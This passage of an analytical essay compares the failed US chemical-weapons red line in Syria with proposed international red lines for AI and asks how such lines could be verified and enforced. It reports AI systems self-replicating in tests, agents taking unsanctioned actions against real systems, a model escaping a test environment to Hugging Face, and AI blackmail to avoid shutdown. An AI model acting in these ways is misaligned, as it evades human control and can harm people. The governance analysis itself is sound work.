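The failure in Syria shows that a public warning from the world's strongest military isn't always enough to deter. The main limit of the case as evidence about deterrence is that it can't show which problem caused the failure, because in 2012 and 2013 the threat was hard to believe, the target was desperate and the assurance was absent, all at once.

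### Whether the threat compelled disarmament

In early September the Senate Foreign Relations Committee voted to authorise up to 60 days of strikes, with a possible 30-day extension. Days later, Kerry remarked at a press conference that Assad could avoid the strikes by handing over "every single bit" of his chemical weapons within a week. Russia, Assad's main backer, took up the idea at once. Syria admitted for the first time that it had chemical weapons and joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a Security Council resolution required it to dismantle the whole programme. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which polices the convention, oversaw the removal and destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals.

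Harvey and Mitton call this "a clear victory" for coercive diplomacy. In their view, Assad and Russian president Vladimir Putin decided that an American air campaign was too risky, even though Washington was promising an "unbelievably small" one. The timing supports them, since it's hard to see why Assad would have chosen that month to give up weapons he had never admitted to owning if nobody had been threatening to bomb him.

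McManus goes further and credits the request to Congress, because the committee vote showed that Obama could get political support for a strike. Her readers objected that support in Congress was collapsing by then, that Assad followed American polls closely, and that Obama, who could have struck at once, had made a strike less likely by asking. She replied that Assad only needed to think Congress might approve. That would be enough to explain the offer, but it doesn't show that going to Congress made a strike more likely, and if Burns and Stravers are right, Obama was trying to make one less likely.

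Compellence is supposed to be harder than deterrence, and Jeffrey Knopf, quoted by Middlebury, where he teaches, calls the reversal in Syria "a nice little academic mystery". The book argues that Russia's backing gave Assad the missing assurance that he could disarm and survive. He knew that Libya's ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, had given up his own weapons programmes and that NATO had later helped to overthrow him. The offer also came soon after the line was crossed, when a violator most fears punishment, as Altman found in the Cuban missile crisis.

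Assad may also have found the demand easier to meet because he didn't meet all of it. Harvey and Mitton wrote in 2015 that Syria was still complying and that American intelligence had validated its list of sites. That has not held up, since the OPCW was never able to confirm that Syria's declaration was complete. According to Al-Bab's *OPCW chief meets Syrian leader chemical weapons talks* (2025), 19 issues with the declaration were outstanding when member states gave Syria 90 days to resolve them. Syria missed the deadline, and the member states suspended its voting rights.

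Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government has given inspectors access. Syria declared 26 chemical-weapons locations in 2013, and Newsday reports that the OPCW suspects there are another 100. The New Arab's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons program recovered* reports that in May 2026 search teams found more than 70 undeclared rockets and aerial bombs, along with ingredients for sarin. The rockets are the same type that hit Ghouta, and Army Times' *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026) adds that the bombs match those from two attacks in 2017. ThePrint reports that by September Syria had also found another production facility and a chemical used to make nerve agents. In a Security Council debate summarised in UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), Britain called the finds further proof of Assad's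 attempt to deceive, and Russia accused the OPCW of assigning blame too quickly.

Nobody knows yet how much of his chemical arsenal Assad kept. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs in August, but those belonged to a category that covers unfilled munitions. On 26 November the Syrian state news agency announced the destruction of a first chemical missile (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026). The OPCW (2026) has started a full reassessment of the programme. Syria's ambassador to the organisation told Flatoff (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026) that he doubts the country's declaration will ever be completely accurate, partly because of Israeli airstrikes.

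The threat of force got Assad to surrender most of the chemical weapons he admitted to having, but he kept the ability to carry out gas attacks. Without the deal, a much larger stockpile would have remained in Syria during the civil war, while Islamic State was taking territory nearby.

### Later attacks and American strikes

The deal also left a gap because Syria did not have to declare or hand over chlorine, which has many industrial uses but is illegal to use as a weapon. By December 2014 the OPCW had compelling evidence of chlorine attacks, and witnesses described helicopters, which pointed to the government. Quillen writes that repeated chlorine attacks drew little international response and that Assad was left wondering where the red line was. In practice, the line had moved again, from chemical weapons in general to sarin.

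In 2017 Assad used sarin again, at Khan Shaykhun, and President Trump struck the Shayrat air base in response. A year later a chlorine attack on Douma killed dozens of people, and the United States, Britain and France responded with joint strikes. A commentary from the think tank CNAS (2018) praises the 2018 strikes for targeting the core of the chemical programme rather than the aircraft that delivered the weapons, and contrasts them with Obama's "analysis paralysis".

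Trump struck Syria in 2017, and Assad's forces used chemical weapons again within a year, which casts some doubt on the view that Obama's only mistake was failing to bomb. The heavier strikes in 2018 may have worked better, but Assad was also winning the war and so had less need of chemical weapons. By 2020, he had stopped using them and appeared to have won.

Assad's fall doesn't fit well with the theory that he used chemical weapons when he felt most threatened. He used none as rebels closed in on Damascus in late 2024, even though the United States was making no particular threat at the time. Moran, Bowen and Knopf suggest that his army was too weak and the collapse too fast for him to use them, but Quillen finds it odd that he didn't even try.

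### American credibility elsewhere

Singh argues that calling off the strike did damage well beyond Syria. Allies in the Middle East, Europe and Asia have cited it when weighing American promises, and he thinks it may have encouraged Putin to send forces to Syria in 2015. France had been ready to join the strikes. *The Thick Red Line*, an article on the crisis and transatlantic relations, describes a disorganised Western response that strained relations between Paris and Washington.

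Many commentators said in 2013 that the United States need not worry about harm to its reputation. Stephen Walt, Fareed Zakaria and others cited the reputation sceptics Press, Mercer and Ted Hopf. Harvey and Mitton object that these sceptics refuted a theory nobody holds, in which only a country's record counts. They argue that past behaviour is one way an adversary learns a country's interests, and that the American record in Iraq between 1991 and 2003 helped make the 2013 threat believable to Assad.

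*Selling Schelling Short*, a 2015 article in the journal *Contemporary Security Policy*, takes a similar position and attributes it to Schelling himself. It argues that critics mistook his remarks about the Cold War for a general law. It reads him as saying that reputation matters most when the same two parties expect to face each other again, and somewhat in very similar crises with someone else. Both articles count the disarmament deal as a success and therefore conclude that Obama's credibility survived, but the weapons Syria did not declare make the deal harder to count as a success.

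The Monkey Cage post identifies a problem with the advice of many of Obama's critics, who told him never to draw a red line he wouldn't enforce and never to use force merely for credibility. If a president decides whether force is worthwhile regardless of what he said earlier, his red lines give no information about what he will do. The post argues that credibility should count for something, but that a president should still accept damage to it when following through would do far too much harm.

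We can't tell from the Syrian case how large that damage was. Allies' complaints are evidence that they were angry, and perhaps that they wanted something from Washington, but a government that complains about American reliability may still rely on the United States. Putin had an ally to rescue in 2015 whatever he thought of Obama, and Singh offers no evidence of how Putin decided to intervene. If *Selling Schelling Short* is right, the best evidence is Assad's own later behaviour. He kept testing the line, mostly with chlorine, as he might if he had learned what he could get away with, but he had started testing it before Obama called off any strike. Many in the Syrian opposition had wanted Obama to uphold the line, as *Syrian Views on Obama's Red Line* (2020) points out, and they had more at stake than American credibility.

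## Proposed red lines for AI

The red lines campaigners have proposed for AI since 2024 are mostly prohibitions. The proposals set thresholds and sketch some ways of enforcing them, but leave governments to decide who would respond to a violation, and how. The campaigners hope governments will make those decisions, as Obama did for the ban on chemical weapons.

### The two main proposals

Chinese and Western scientists drew up the first proposal in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of computing's Turing Award, took part. On the second day the scientists presented their lines to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*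 (2024) lists five, and leaves room for more:

- Replication or improvement: no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and help. This includes building new systems of similar or greater ability.
- Power seeking: no system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- Weapons: no system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
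- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- Deception: no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines.

The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception concern what a system can do, so a company could cross them by training a model with those abilities, even if the model never harms anyone. All five lines describe the conduct or abilities of AI systems, but a threat of punishment has to influence a developer or the government that oversees it.

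The second proposal is the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, worked with a research centre at Berkeley to launch it at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025) reports more than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations among the first signatories. The signatories urge governments to agree on red lines, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

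The campaign endorses no specific list of red lines. Its website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, gives ten examples, including giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons and building systems that humans can't shut down. The campaign leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This probably made the call easier to sign, but the signatories haven't agreed on where any line should be.

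### The 2026 deadline

By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement. The campaign's timetable was more modest than its headline demand. By the end of the year, the campaign hoped for a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or a joint statement by willing states launching them.

On 7 September Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, urged the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains to agree on red lines. "The need for AI governance is widely acknowledged, but where is the action?" he asked (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). He also wanted independent verification and common safety limits (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'*, 2026). A week later he wrote in an open letter that voluntary self-regulation by AI companies was "nowhere near sufficient" (Global Issues, *Countries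 must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'*, 2026).

Leaders and ministers from 20 countries signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), as did the president of the European Commission. They asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. Neither the United States nor China was listed as a signatory.

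On 24 September the organisers of the Global Call made a narrower request. CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) asked governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, until developers can do it safely. It also called for immediate negotiations on international thresholds and an authority able to verify them. Two months later UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, as reported in Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Even if they meet that schedule, the framework will come almost eleven months after the campaign's deadline.

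An agreement on red lines would work as a commitment device only under certain conditions. Someone would have to detect a violation early enough to act on it. A named party would have to respond, and lose something if it didn't. Those who held back would also need to expect their rivals to do the same.

### Recognising a crossing

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but they were split on whether red lines were a good response. Almost all favoured more transparency.

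The interviewers invited 182 people based on published work, workshop papers or personal recommendations. The interviews show that informed researchers disagree, but we can't infer from them what most AI researchers think.

Even supporters of red lines thought they were hard to specify. A forecasting researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. Anyone can check whether a model has reached a particular test score, but the score may have little to do with the risk. "Self-improvement" is closer to what people fear, but AI tools already help write the code for new AI systems, so it's hard to say where it begins. Another interviewee expected that any threshold fixed now would look "pretty silly" later.

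The weapons line has a similar difficulty, because somebody has to estimate how much a model helps. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds no consensus on the best way to estimate this. The methods engineers use to assess risk at nuclear plants assume they can list the ways a system might fail, which nobody can yet do for a general-purpose AI model.

Supporters reply that careful drafting can shrink the grey area. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes marking one boundary for clearly acceptable behaviour and another for clearly unacceptable behaviour, then using case studies to narrow the gap. Its attempt to define "power-seeking" shows how hard this is. The essay suggests counting any action that leaves a system much better able to achieve its goals later. That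 would seem to include acquiring more computing power for a harmless task, which is the kind of case the definition was meant to exclude.

Some people think self-replication is an easier red line to define, and researchers have tested for it. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two openly available models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, had crossed this line. The researchers had given each model software tools and told it to copy itself, and in many trials it produced a separate working copy. Critics objected that copying files is easy for ordinary software, and that a model operating outside human control would also have to obtain money and computers and evade attempts to shut it down.

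The IDAIS wording doesn't settle whether the models crossed the line. Humans had asked for the copies and supplied the tools, so in one sense they had approved and helped. But the line also forbids the ability to replicate without human approval and help, and the models had shown at least part of that ability. Nobody was responsible for deciding whether this counted as a crossing. Meta and Alibaba left the models available, and no government publicly treated the announcement as one.

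In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published tests of the separate skills a model would need to copy itself. The best models could rent computers and write programs that spread by themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. Later models did better. Salami tactics are easy here because each new model is only a little more capable than the last.

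One former company researcher in the interviews called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Schelling's "no gas" rule has the same appeal, but campaigners have not yet found an equally simple rule for replication.

### Seeing it in time

A company could cross a clear line without outsiders knowing. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view, half expected that if a model could do AI research, the company would keep it for its own use, and only a fifth expected a public release. Secrecy would give the company an advantage over its competitors, and the model might speed up its research long before anyone outside could test it.

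Some red lines are also found to have been crossed only after something has gone wrong. Türk suggested that AI is too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid shutdown, but by the time anyone discovers either, it is already happening. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a July 2026 disclosure by the AI Security Institute. During ten test runs, the institute recorded nineteen events in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people, and the testers noticed too late to prevent them.

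Campaigners respond by proposing earlier checks. IDAIS wants governments to register the largest training runs, and the September statement would give independent auditors access to systems that companies use only internally. Companies have started to accept parts of this. Brakel notes in *We must pressure AI companies* (2026) that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed on-site inspectors. Both companies also signed the Paris Call on 9 November, along with six governments and eight other companies. In the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), the signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating models and agree to publish findings that aren't sensitive. The French version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), includes verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version omits it.

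Supporters also want developers to prove in advance that their systems won't cross a line. The OECD essay concedes that developers of current language models "probably" can't do this. A government that strictly enforced this requirement would therefore have to block almost every advanced model, including many harmless ones. It would be giving up so much that companies have good reason to doubt it would follow through. A government that accepted weaker evidence would be more credible but would miss some crossings.

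Several of the interviewees who doubted red lines preferred mandatory reporting. Reporting would help outsiders see when a line had been crossed, but it wouldn't commit anyone to respond.

### Who has to respond

The Global Call's website describes a likely combination of three layers. A treaty would harmonise the rules, national regulators would license advanced systems and impose "severe penalties", and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would verify compliance. The national regulators would be the declarers and the companies the targets, but no state has yet accepted the role of declarer under such a treaty.

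The leaders' call in September is less demanding. If a red line is crossed, its proposed response is to "convene states", which might be a useful first step but commits them only to a meeting.

Existing national rules don't substitute for international red lines. Schwab and colleagues examined rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that host no leading developer, including the European Union. Only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law. Prohibitions cover what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, "so enforcement waits on harm". Almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI can act on what they find, and outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. The sample leaves out the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. The researchers argue that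 countries can close some of these gaps before anyone agrees on international red lines.

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that one of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The model seems to have crossed, or come close to crossing, the IDAIS cyberattack line, although it's debatable whether it caused "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". Fifteen state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence, Stanciuc reports, and California sued the company in November, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). But these officials were not enforcing an agreed AI red line, and OpenAI could not have known beforehand which officials would act or what they would demand.

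The campaign points to the Chemical Weapons Convention as proof that states can do better. The convention's verification body has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. That total excludes undeclared weapons, such as those Assad failed to declare.

### The cost of backing down

Penalties discourage developers from crossing a red line, but they don't give regulators a reason to impose them. A government with a leading AI company in its country would damage its own industry by enforcing the rules, so it might prefer to overlook a violation.

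*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a treaty in which NATO members and China cap the computing power that developers can use to train a model. If the signatories cannot switch off each other's AI infrastructure, Finke expects reputation to be the main reason to comply. Political scientists disagree about how much a broken promise damages a state's reputation, and Finke adds that a good reputation may be worth less if advanced AI makes trade with other countries less valuable.

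Licensing is the most promising part of the campaign's reply, because it changes what happens if the government does nothing. A model that could otherwise go ahead stays off the market until it is licensed, so a government that wants to back down has to approve the model openly. This resembles Schelling's idea of leaving the next move to the other side. Governments can still get around the commitment by granting licences too easily or changing the law.

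AI companies have already drawn some lines with stated responses. The Global Call quotes one from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Under it, OpenAI would "halt further development" of models with a critical level of cyberattack ability until it had specified adequate safeguards. This line has a threshold and a response, but OpenAI is both the declarer and the target. As the September statement puts it, companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits".

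A leading company could lose much of its revenue and its position in the race by halting, so only a very large penalty for backing down would make it halt. Events at Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, suggest that the penalty is smaller than that. Since 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026, before any pause had taken place, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones carried on.

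Critics did punish Anthropic publicly. In November a group that included Nobel and Turing prizewinners signed a statement calling it "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the February decision (*Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, The Next Web, 2026). But the criticism came nine months after the decision, and Anthropic has not restored the commitment.

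On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current ones. This weakens the suspicion that a company judging itself will always deny a crossing, since Anthropic announced this one early and named itself as the party responsible. But it had already removed the policy's obligation to pause, the response that would have hurt it most. The policy now mainly required it to assess the risks and publish its reasoning.

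According to the Global Call's website, Anthropic insisted in early 2026 that a $200 million contract with the US Department of War keep the company's restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. This is good evidence that Anthropic will give up money for a principle. But giving up one contract is a much smaller sacrifice than halting development, and it doesn't leave the company behind its rivals in building better models.

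### Whether rivals would hold back too

In the worked example, a target that expected an attack anyway had less reason to comply. Competition has a similar effect on AI developers. A company that stops at a line may lose its lead to one that doesn't, even if nobody punishes either, so it needs some assurance about its rivals as well as the regulator. Anthropic gave this as its reason for dropping the pause. OpenAI's framework, revised in April 2025, also allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

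A treaty is supposed to provide that assurance. The campaign argues that rival governments share an interest in avoiding disasters, and points out that they negotiated treaties on nuclear proliferation and biological weapons during the Cold War. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons, and their presidents discussed guardrails for AI in 2026. The campaign also cites the Mine Ban Treaty, which smaller countries concluded without the largest military powers. That precedent is less helpful for AI, because the United States and China oversee most of the leading developers.

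A narrow agreement might be easier to reach. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the UN Security Council in September that every country could support a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also proposed systems that would let states evaluate and verify frontier AI. A bioweapons ban would demand little restraint from any company that doesn't want to help make weapons, while limits on AI self-improvement would demand much more because companies want to use it for their ordinary research.

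Any such agreement would depend on verification. One interviewee from a leading AI company expected it to be "a nightmare", and others thought enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance. Brakel wants governments to invest in hardware that could verify a future deal between the United States and China. Finke describes a stronger proposal, in which the signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any of them can stop development by withholding its key. That would come close to burning a bridge, but the infrastructure for it doesn't exist yet.

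Without it, states would probably insist on a way to leave. Finke recommends letting a signatory withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the time the fastest builders have needed to complete a frontier data centre. This would protect signatories if an outsider started to catch up, and might persuade more states to join, but each signatory would also know that the others could leave in four months.
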